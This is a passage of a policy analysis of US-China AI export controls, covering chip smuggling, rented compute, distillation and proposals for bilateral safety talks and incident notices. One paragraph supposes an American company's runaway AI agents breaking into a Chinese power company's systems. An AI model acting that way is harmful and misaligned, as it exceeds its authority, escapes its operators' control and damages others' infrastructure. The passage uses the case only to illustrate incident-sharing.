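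McGuire considers two other ways to change Beijing's mind. The first is for Washington to loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing keeps its promises and doesn't use its stronger AI against the United States. He rejects this because it makes American security depend on Chinese goodwill. The second is to leave things as they are until an AI disaster frightens Chinese leaders into cooperating, much as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders. He objects that this means relying on a catastrophe.

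But Washington could also keep the present controls and exchange safety methods in the meantime, without trusting Beijing or waiting for a disaster. McGuire's plan is a gamble too. It works only if the lead more than doubles and Beijing responds to the growing threat by negotiating. Beijing might instead race harder or try to disrupt American AI projects.

The plan also takes time. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. An agreement on models of that strength would come too late if it had to wait for a two-year gap.

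### Keeping talks and controls apart

Sheehan's plan, in which each country makes AI safer for its own reasons, does not require China to fall further behind. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also wants talks without bargaining over chips, rejecting any exchange of "chips for safety". He considers a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep even more off the agenda, including open-source policy and access to American models. Liu Chong's framework would also leave the controls in place.

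The two governments have mostly worked this way in 2026. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they did not discuss chip controls at the Beijing summit, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). They did agree there to resume official AI talks, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, despite the new rule on rented chips, Trump did not mention AI chips in his opening remarks, and China left them out of its account of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

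McGuire would also keep export controls out of the talks, but his proposal depends on the controls changing what Beijing wants. Sheehan and Singer think talks can be useful even if the controls don't do that. But their approach requires Washington to make a difficult judgment about which information would make Chinese AI safer without making it much stronger.

RAND suggests distinguishing technical from non-technical exchange. Technical exchange deals with how to train, test or understand a model, and a developer can often use the same knowledge to build a better one. Non-technical exchange deals with how companies and governments manage risk. They could compare their rules for reporting incidents or discuss which model abilities should count as red lines. Non-technical exchange reveals fewer engineering secrets, so RAND thinks it is safer.

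It still carries some risk. RAND compares safety measures to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. An army that would not trust an unreliable model with a drone swarm might trust a slightly better one that was still unsafe. American officials once feared, similarly, that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons closer to launch readiness if they had better locks.

### What the two countries could share

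Incident notices are probably the easiest case. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Washington could tell Beijing when the break-in began, which computers the agents were using and whether anyone had stopped them. China would learn that an American model was capable of such a break-in, but not how to build the model. Beijing could more easily tell the accident from a deliberate attack, and the power company could respond sooner.

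The direct line the two governments agreed on in September is meant for such alerts. By mid-November, they had not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China may have some useful experience here, since all three of its AI regulations required some form of incident reporting as of January 2025, according to RAND.

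Testing methods are harder to share safely. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A good test of hacking ability might consist of realistic targets and a program that scores each attempt. A developer could also train a model on this test by letting it attack the targets thousands of times and reinforcing whatever raised its score. Sharing the whole test would help a Chinese laboratory notice a dangerous ability before publishing a model, but it would also give the laboratory a ready-made way to improve that ability.

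The two sides could reduce this risk by discussing how to design tests while keeping the tasks secret, much as Knight and Singer suggest for red teams. Singer also wants American AI companies to help officials decide what is safe to share, though officials would have to bear in mind that the companies have their own interests. Sheehan would move to broader discussion of testing if the details seemed too risky. General advice helps less, however, because a laboratory that knows it should test whether a model can help design a pathogen still has to write a good test.

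Helping Chinese companies secure their model weights involves a different trade-off. IFP warns that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal American companies' weights. If American experts helped Chinese companies protect theirs, criminals would find it harder to steal a powerful closed model and remove its safeguards. But the same protection would keep out American spies, whom Washington may need to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing. Details of American defences could also help Chinese hackers find weaknesses in them. Washington could more safely share general practices, such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights. Security help would not protect models whose developers publish the weights.

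Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Sharing them could do the most to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but China might also gain the most from them. RAND gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope to use it to check whether a system is safe, but their discoveries have sometimes inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to companies short of chips.

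The United States would give away little by discussing the basic idea of a technique that is already public, such as the method for training AI on human feedback that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published in 2017. For newer work, RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but argues that even a few months' technical lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. That is a reasonable concern about a new technique that makes models much more capable. It is a weaker reason to withhold one that mostly makes them safer, because Chinese models would be more dangerous during the delay.

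### A longer lead and preparation for a deal

IFP's plan combines some of the pressure McGuire favors with immediate preparation for an agreement. It responds to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers.

Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations would extend the American lead. They include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, better protection for model weights, and more electricity and data centres at home. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. It hopes for a lead of more than two years in the best case, which looks optimistic on its own numbers. It starts from a lead of eight months and adds about seven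 for stopping distillation, based on an American industry estimate. Other measures would have to add at least nine more months to reach two years, and IFP expects "several" months from tighter controls.

Another two recommendations deal with international cooperation. IFP wants Washington to use its talks with Beijing to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI, and to start discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use and where. It also wants countries with national AI institutes, including China, to work together on both tasks. These steps would not commit the United States to slowing down now. Governments would first set thresholds by identifying which kinds of automated research were likely to be severely dangerous. If companies crossed one, governments would encourage them to shift staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing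 AI.

McGuire also wants a longer lead, but he thinks an effective agreement is out of reach until China's position gets much worse. IFP would start the technical preparation now, while the gap is still about eight months. This seems sensible, because engineers need time to develop ways of checking an agreement, regardless of which country wants it most. IFP also warns that a long lead might not last. Thieves could erase it by stealing model weights, and developers may be getting at least ten times more out of each unit of training compute every year, so Chinese companies will eventually be able to build systems that they can't build today.

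### Easing the controls for safety commitments

Trading chips for safety seems to have attracted more public rejections than detailed plans. Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to proposing one. He supported the controls in 2023 but began to doubt them as Chinese models improved. On an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, he had about 30 conversations about AI and was surprised by how often people raised safety unprompted.

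Mallaby argued in *The New York Times* that the controls had failed, but he told *The Wire China* in May 2026 that he would not give them up unilaterally. He said talks could begin while the controls remained, and that removing or loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured an agreement.

Mallaby proposes something like the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Both governments would review powerful models before release and control how companies released them, as regulators do with medicines. Companies could not publish the weights of such models. Other countries would get access to AI if they accepted the same rules. Mallaby thinks they would have little choice, since none of them can produce all the AI technology it needs.

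Mallaby concentrates on open-weight models because nobody can recall them. In a podcast debate with McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he explained that Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off attackers in Mexico who used Claude and ChatGPT, but an attacker with a downloaded model can carry on. He thinks Beijing will want to restrict such models at home once Chinese companies can build something like Mythos. But it might still let them publish versions abroad, where the damage would fall on others, so he thinks an agreement would be necessary.

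Mallaby isn't sure that a deal is possible, but thinks it would be a mistake not to try. His Chinese translator warned him that elites discuss safety but the Communist Party has little desire to do anything except accelerate. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that a treaty on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear weapons, because people can use the same model for good and bad purposes.

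McGuire replied in the debate that Biden's officials had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it far riskier than a large American lead, because they expected to give away technology and get little back. He also pointed out that if banning dangerous open-weight models is in China's interest, Beijing could agree to it without American chips. This is a strong objection to offering chips for something China wants anyway. It applies less to rules on what Chinese companies publish abroad, because Beijing may need another reason to accept those.

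Washington could also offer access to the American market instead of chips, as MacCarthy (2026) suggests in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. A neutral body would set safety standards covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and independent auditors would test models against them. Websites and cloud companies could host a Chinese open-weight model for American users only if it passed. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to make their models safer, while the chip controls could stay. American customers would benefit too, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models. The proposal's weakness is that removing a model from a website doesn't erase the copies people have already downloaded.

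China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. Chinese experts could perhaps use it to repair flaws in their own software. But Washington would have to watch them closely to prevent them from using its outputs to train a Chinese equivalent.

### Whether Washington can use the controls as leverage

Export controls give Washington something to trade only if it is willing to lift them. But the main reason for the controls is that stronger Chinese AI would be dangerous, and that reason would still apply after Beijing signed a safety agreement. China could stop its companies from publishing powerful models and still use the chips it gained in return for cyberattacks or weapons research.

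Mallaby thinks the United States would lose little by giving up the controls because they have left China only about six months behind. If so, China would also gain little from their removal and should not concede much for it, which is a serious problem for his proposed trade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that hardware controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. If McGuire is right that the controls will hurt China more as AI needs more compute, Beijing has more reason to make concessions to get them lifted, but Washington has less reason to lift them.

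In military power, the United States loses roughly what China gains from better chips. Both can still benefit from a deal, but only if the United States gains more from China's safety commitments than China loses by making them. Restrictions on the most dangerous open-weight models might meet this test because Beijing has its own reasons to want some of those restrictions. A promise to stop developing stronger military AI almost certainly would not meet it.

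It is also unclear how much Beijing wants the chips. Trivium China and MLex both interpret the silence about chip controls at the Beijing summit as a sign that China now cares less about getting them lifted. That would fit its efforts to discourage purchases of the H20 and H200. But Garcia Herrero's comments in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* suggest that Beijing still badly wants to prevent new controls.

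These accounts are compatible. Beijing may care more about keeping access to the rented chips and chipmaking tools its companies still use than about buying more American chips. If so, Washington might get more by agreeing not to add controls than by lifting old ones, and it would keep its existing restrictions. But McGuire and IFP want to close the remaining gaps as soon as possible, which would leave Washington with fewer new controls it could promise not to add.

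Washington has made a safety bargain harder by easing export controls for reasons unrelated to safety. It allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. According to Head Topics, Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing can get chips by paying or waiting, it has little reason to offer safety commitments in return.

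Another difficulty is that chips keep working for years after delivery. If China broke its promises a month after receiving them, Washington could stop further sales but could not take back the chips. McGuire acknowledged in the debate that rented computing power is easier to withdraw. But Mallaby asked whether Washington would know which accounts to close, since Chinese developers could use front companies.

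The customer checks in the November 2026 rule might help with that. The Commerce Department could, in principle, license large rentals to Chinese companies as long as China kept an agreement. But after Washington's reversals over the H20, Beijing may not want its AI industry to depend on a service that a future president could switch off.

McGuire avoids the leverage problem because he does not intend to trade the controls. Sheehan and Singer avoid it too, but their approach gives Washington no obvious way to get Beijing to do more than it already wants to.

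### How the gap affects each side's willingness to sign

McGuire's plan would make China more eager to limit AI, but it could make the United States less eager, because a country two years ahead has more to lose from an agreement and less reason to fear its rival. The table compares the two countries' reasons for accepting limits on AI development.

| American lead | China's reason to sign | The United States' reason to sign |
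|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak if the limits would keep it behind, stronger if they would leave the two countries level | Strong, because China might soon overtake it |
| Large | Strong, because limits on American AI would reduce a threat that China cannot match | Weak, unless it fears losing control of its own AI or expects the lead to disappear |

Some evidence already supports the bottom right of the table. The US lead was only about eight months when Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead", according to *Why the US and China Are Suddenly Talking About AI Safety*. He may be right that a lead makes Washington more comfortable talking. But an agreement to limit AI would require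 Washington to give up some of its advantage, while talks require it to give up little.

How much each country gave up would depend on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead and both countries agree to stop at the level American models have reached. China could keep advancing for about two years until it caught up, so the agreement would not restrict it at first, but the United States would lose its lead. If both countries slowed down in proportion, China would stay behind, and Salib thinks Beijing will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second. McGuire answers that a weak China would settle for less. It might, but the superior models that would help Washington punish Chinese cheating would also make it hard for Beijing to punish American cheating.

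Each government's willingness to sign depends on how it expects the gap to change, as well as on the gap's current size. If both think the American lead will grow, China should want to sign soon and the United States should want to wait. If they think it will shrink, these incentives reverse. McGuire's plan depends on convincing Beijing that the gap will keep growing, but succeeding would also give Washington a reason to put off the agreement.

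Mallaby's narrower deal may work better when the gap is small, because once Chinese companies can build powerful hacking models, Beijing has to worry about criminals using them in China. MacCarthy reports that Beijing is already moving towards requiring China's most capable models to be closed. Exchanging incident notices and general advice on testing depends even less on the gap, because it would help both countries without limiting how fast either develops AI.

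To set stricter limits, the governments could follow IFP's approach and agree on danger thresholds before anyone reaches them. Neither country would have to slow down on the day it signed. But the country in the lead would probably reach a threshold first and would then have to decide whether to keep its promise while its rival was still catching up.

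## Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese AI models are several months behind American ones, but that alone does not show the controls work. China might have been behind anyway, because American companies started earlier and have more money. Supporters of withholding need to show that China is further behind than it would be if its companies could buy any chip they could afford. Nobody can observe that situation, so the evidence has to come from how many chips Chinese companies have, how they got them, and what happens when they can't get more.

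### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many test results into a single score for each model. It finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American by that measure, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) used a figure of eight months in August 2026. A later IFP study put the gap at about 6.5 months, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

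| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | The best Chinese and American models, across many tests |
| Institute for Progress | 6.5 months | The best Chinese and American models |
| McGuire | 8 months | Chinese and American AI overall |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open-weight and closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Performance on cyber tasks |

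The four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, so it is the easiest to misread. It is still a useful guide because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. The British figure covers only one kind of ability. McGuire's eight-month figure matches CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

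It is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in September said that China had continuously narrowed it despite the restrictions. Qian disagrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, pointing out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. She thinks many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek R1. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, says that by late November the gap might have been heading for nine months. At that time, the best Chinese model scored 47 on one widely used index and the best American model scored 65. However, the company behind the index had just changed its methods in ways that hurt Chinese models, so those scores are weak evidence of a trend.

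### How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

IFP also put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, which makes a lag of 6.5 months look surprisingly short. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. AI companies use much more computing power each year, and they also find methods that get more out of each chip. Researchers combine the two as "effective compute", in which a method that is twice as efficient counts the same as twice as many chips. When effective compute grows quickly, a country with a sixteenth of the chips reaches any given level fairly soon after the leader:

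lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 16-fold gap gives a lag of 2.77 ÷ 2.56 years, or about 13 months. IFP likewise estimates that the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation, according to a summary by the blogger Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. (The 13-fold growth rate reproduces IFP's figure by design, so the sum illustrates the reasoning but does not confirm it.)

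On the same assumptions, doubling the compute gap would add only about three months to the lag. Large changes in chip supply therefore change the lag fairly little, so a short lag does not prove that the controls have failed.

China would have less compute than the United States even without controls, because its companies have less money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five big American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, or about 7.5 times the $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely and compute were proportional to spending, the formula would give a lag of about nine months instead of 13. By this very rough estimate, the controls would explain about four of the 13 months and smaller budgets the rest.

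The real effect could be larger. McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations debate that without the controls China would have used state subsidies to build some of the world's largest AI data centres. It could also be smaller, because Chinese laboratories might not have been able to pay for many more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress that the controls and a lack of capital together keep Chinese laboratories short of compute.

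### Why China makes so few AI chips

IFP estimates that Chinese companies can now use computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips, and that this will rise to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, ServerNews reports. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would still come from American-designed chips, which Chinese companies buy under licence, smuggle or rent abroad.

Chinese factories make relatively few AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4 per cent for 2026. IFP's figure is 1 to 2 per cent, but it compares Huawei with all American production. In testimony to Congress, Feith quoted IFP's underlying numbers, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips from Huawei and 6.89 million from the United States.

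Anthropic benefits if people believe the controls work, but DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has described the same shortage. He told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its Chinese customers. Liang called the problem "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years. He had some reason to blame a supplier when talking to investors, but his figures fit the outside estimates.

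One bottleneck is lithography, the step that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it does not ship them to China. SMIC, China's main chipmaker, relies on older machines that use 193-nanometre light. To print the finest features, it has to expose a layer several times. Each extra pass takes time and adds another chance that a slight misalignment will ruin the chip.

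In September 2026 CNAS estimated that 26 per cent of SMIC's most advanced chips were usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. At those rates, SMIC has to start about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict servicing of the older chipmaking machines as well, since factories cannot run them for long without repairs and spare parts.

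High-bandwidth memory is the other bottleneck, and Epoch AI considers it the main obstacle to higher Huawei output. Manufacturers stack thin layers of memory and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. Huawei can have finished processors that it cannot sell because it has no memory to put beside them. The shortage may ease. Heffernan reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of a recent type.

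Chinese chips are also weaker. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips into one system. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that data moved between the chips in one such system less than half as fast as in Nvidia's equivalent, although Huawei was catching up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

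Huawei is improving faster than some analysts expected. The Institute for Progress once thought the company would not have a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, though the launch date doesn't indicate how many it can make. Beijing has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres by 2028, in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese. Limited chip production could delay the plan, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026).

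Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. China could still have a severe shortage, because if the government keeps foreign chips out, Chinese chipmakers can reach that share without meeting demand.

### Chips bought under licence

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before Washington began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch counts them as equivalent to 220,000 H100s. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, which implies about 1.5 million H20s. The conversion understates their value for running finished models, because the H20 has fast memory.

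Legal imports have since fallen to very low levels. American officials approved some shipments of less advanced chips in 2026, but Chinese regulators blocked them from entering the country, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman US Intelligence Reportedly Identified*. Beijing now restricts these chips more tightly than Washington does.

Chinese companies would buy many more chips if both governments let them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without acting on it. Based on IFP's figure, these chips would have increased China's total compute by about a quarter. The companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, but this is still good evidence that the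 controls make a difference, because two companies with plenty of money tried to buy chips and could not.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute.

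Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. These adjustments gave a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

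The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but nobody knows the real detection rate, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply far more smuggling than one of 80 per cent. Estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk are also similar, but they give little independent support because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

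Trade statistics suggest that a lot of smuggling continued in 2026. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. Many are ordinary servers that anyone can export, but Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia, which points to AI systems. They claim that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the full data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check that total.

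Nvidia has said that smuggling is not a significant problem. The Megaspeed case makes this hard to believe, although much about it remains unproven. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's data centres. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had installed.

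The following month, Bloomberg found loan documents showing some of Nvidia's newest equipment in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian summary, *Bloomberg* (2026). One company there had used a GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of about $14 million. The rack weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, and Jensen Huang had said such equipment was too hard to smuggle. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had moved it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said press reports about its supply chain lacked verifiable evidence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*.

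One rack shows that the newest equipment can be smuggled, but the missing 50,000 chips matter far more for China's total. The case also raises doubts about enforcement. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, Commerce reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and it blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November, after the scandal broke. ChinaTalk reports that Trump then successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and raises the question of whether Commerce will enforce the November rule.

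### Rented chips

Before the November rule, IFP forecast that the compute Chinese companies rent abroad would grow from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute. Its April estimate, made before it rebuilt its model, was more than a third, so all these shares are rough.

Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because data centres abroad hold them in large clusters that suit frontier training, while many of China's own chips sit in smaller ones. When ChinaTalk counts only compute that a company could use to train the most advanced models, rented chips make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories,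 which Singh names as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. China cannot legally import these chips, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them.

ChinaTalk has also modelled the November rule's effect on China. Every additional 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would set back the country's supply of frontier compute by a little more than a month, as of the end of 2028. Blocking half would set it back by more than five months. The delay to China's AI models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, because companies can copy methods or distil stronger models.

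How much the rule will stop is uncertain. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. The exemption for recommender systems may be another gap, because an inspector would struggle to tell whether a cluster was ranking videos or training a language model. Most of this capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where the operator of the two largest sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs recommender systems on an enormous scale.

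Early signs suggest that the rule hurts. Zhipu has reportedly postponed model releases because it has fewer advanced chips to use, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. A few weeks of disruption can't show whether the effect will last, because suppliers may just be waiting for licences.

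### Distillation

Distillation may explain much of the difference between the 13-month lead IFP would expect from compute alone and the 6.5-month lead it finds. A laboratory that trains its model on a stronger model's answers still needs chips, but it skips many of the experiments and much of the data collection that the original developer had to do.

CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. The FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of this in September 2026. That month, according to NDTV, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own users to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own. That would be closer to reselling Claude than to distilling it, though Moonshot could also have trained on the answers. Beijing denies the American claims.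 It accused Washington of a "double standard" and threatened to retaliate against any further action.

Most of the public evidence comes from American companies that lose business to cheaper Chinese models, but some comes from China. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's labs depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves the labs from building their own supply of data. These statements are more convincing because neither source had an obvious reason to help Anthropic.

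Nobody has shown how much distillation contributes. Transformer points out that we do not know how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. IFP credits distillation with closing about half of the 13-month gap, but other methods could also help to close it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a laboratory with few chips can also invent better algorithms or reproduce the leaders' innovations.

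If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, American companies could widen the lead themselves by protecting their models better. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. Developers also increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy, and this is reportedly a problem for DeepSeek. Enforcement won't be easy, because merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao sell access to Claude through services that relay questions via servers in other countries.

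### Self-sufficiency and Nvidia's argument

Critics accept that the controls hurt Chinese companies but think they help China in the long run. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Chinese laboratories have kept pace despite the controls, that Huawei is rebuilding the whole chip supply chain inside China, and that the disruption has cost chip companies in the United States and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars. The chip shortage has also made Chinese engineers more efficient. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* adds that the shortage helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve its users can let foreign firms with Nvidia chips do it instead.

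That last effect is awkward for people who support the controls because they fear catastrophe. If a lack of chips leads Chinese laboratories to publish powerful models, the controls may give criminals access to more of them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, so the effect may be fading.

Nvidia's case for selling to China rests on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running code on its chips, and to move to another company's chips they would have to rewrite and retest much of that code. If Washington cuts Chinese developers off, they have to make Huawei's system work, and Huawei can then sell a proven alternative to the rest of the world. In October 2025 Huang warned that a policy that loses America half the world's AI developers would hurt it more than help it in the long run, according to hirado.hu's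 *Kína megelőzheti az Egyesült Államokat a mesterséges intelligencia technológiában* (2025). Nvidia stands to profit from these sales. It still took $7.88 billion from customers with headquarters in China and Hong Kong in the quarter to July 2026, although very little of that came from advanced data-centre chips shipped to China, according to company accounts cited in Heffernan's *The Nvidia Honeypot*.

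DeepSeek's shift toward Huawei gives this argument some support. The company is rewriting its software for Huawei's system and plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. Singh notes, however, that other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA.

Selling China more American chips would keep it dependent on them only if Beijing allowed the imports, and Beijing has been blocking American chips to build up its own industry. It started its main programmes to develop Chinese chips years before the controls. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, described the effect of a supply of American chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, selling chips would give Chinese laboratories more compute now without making China more dependent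 later.

The case for the controls also depends on timing. Transformer accepts that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but argues that the next few years count most if AI soon starts to automate its own research. OpenAI's plans for an automated research assistant involve about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Someone who expects slower progress in AI has more reason to worry about how strong Huawei will be in 2032.

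Rhodium Group's forecasts make it possible to compare the two risks. Rhodium estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies, a broader measure than IFP's 16-to-1 ratio for training.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
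| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the critics are right, strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow strongly, while a looser policy keeps it weak. The gap in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under either policy, but strict controls give the United States a much larger advantage until then. If Chinese chipmaking would develop at the same speed anyway, strict controls leave a wider gap in both years. The self-sufficiency argument therefore holds only if strict controls boost Chinese production more than these scenarios allow, or if what happens after 2030 matters most.

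### What a comparison of models leaves out

The controls may have the least effect on China's best model, which is what both sides tend to judge them by. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls can affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A determined company can gather enough chips to train one strong model, but it needs many more to serve millions of users, run thousands of AI agents and try out ideas for the next model.

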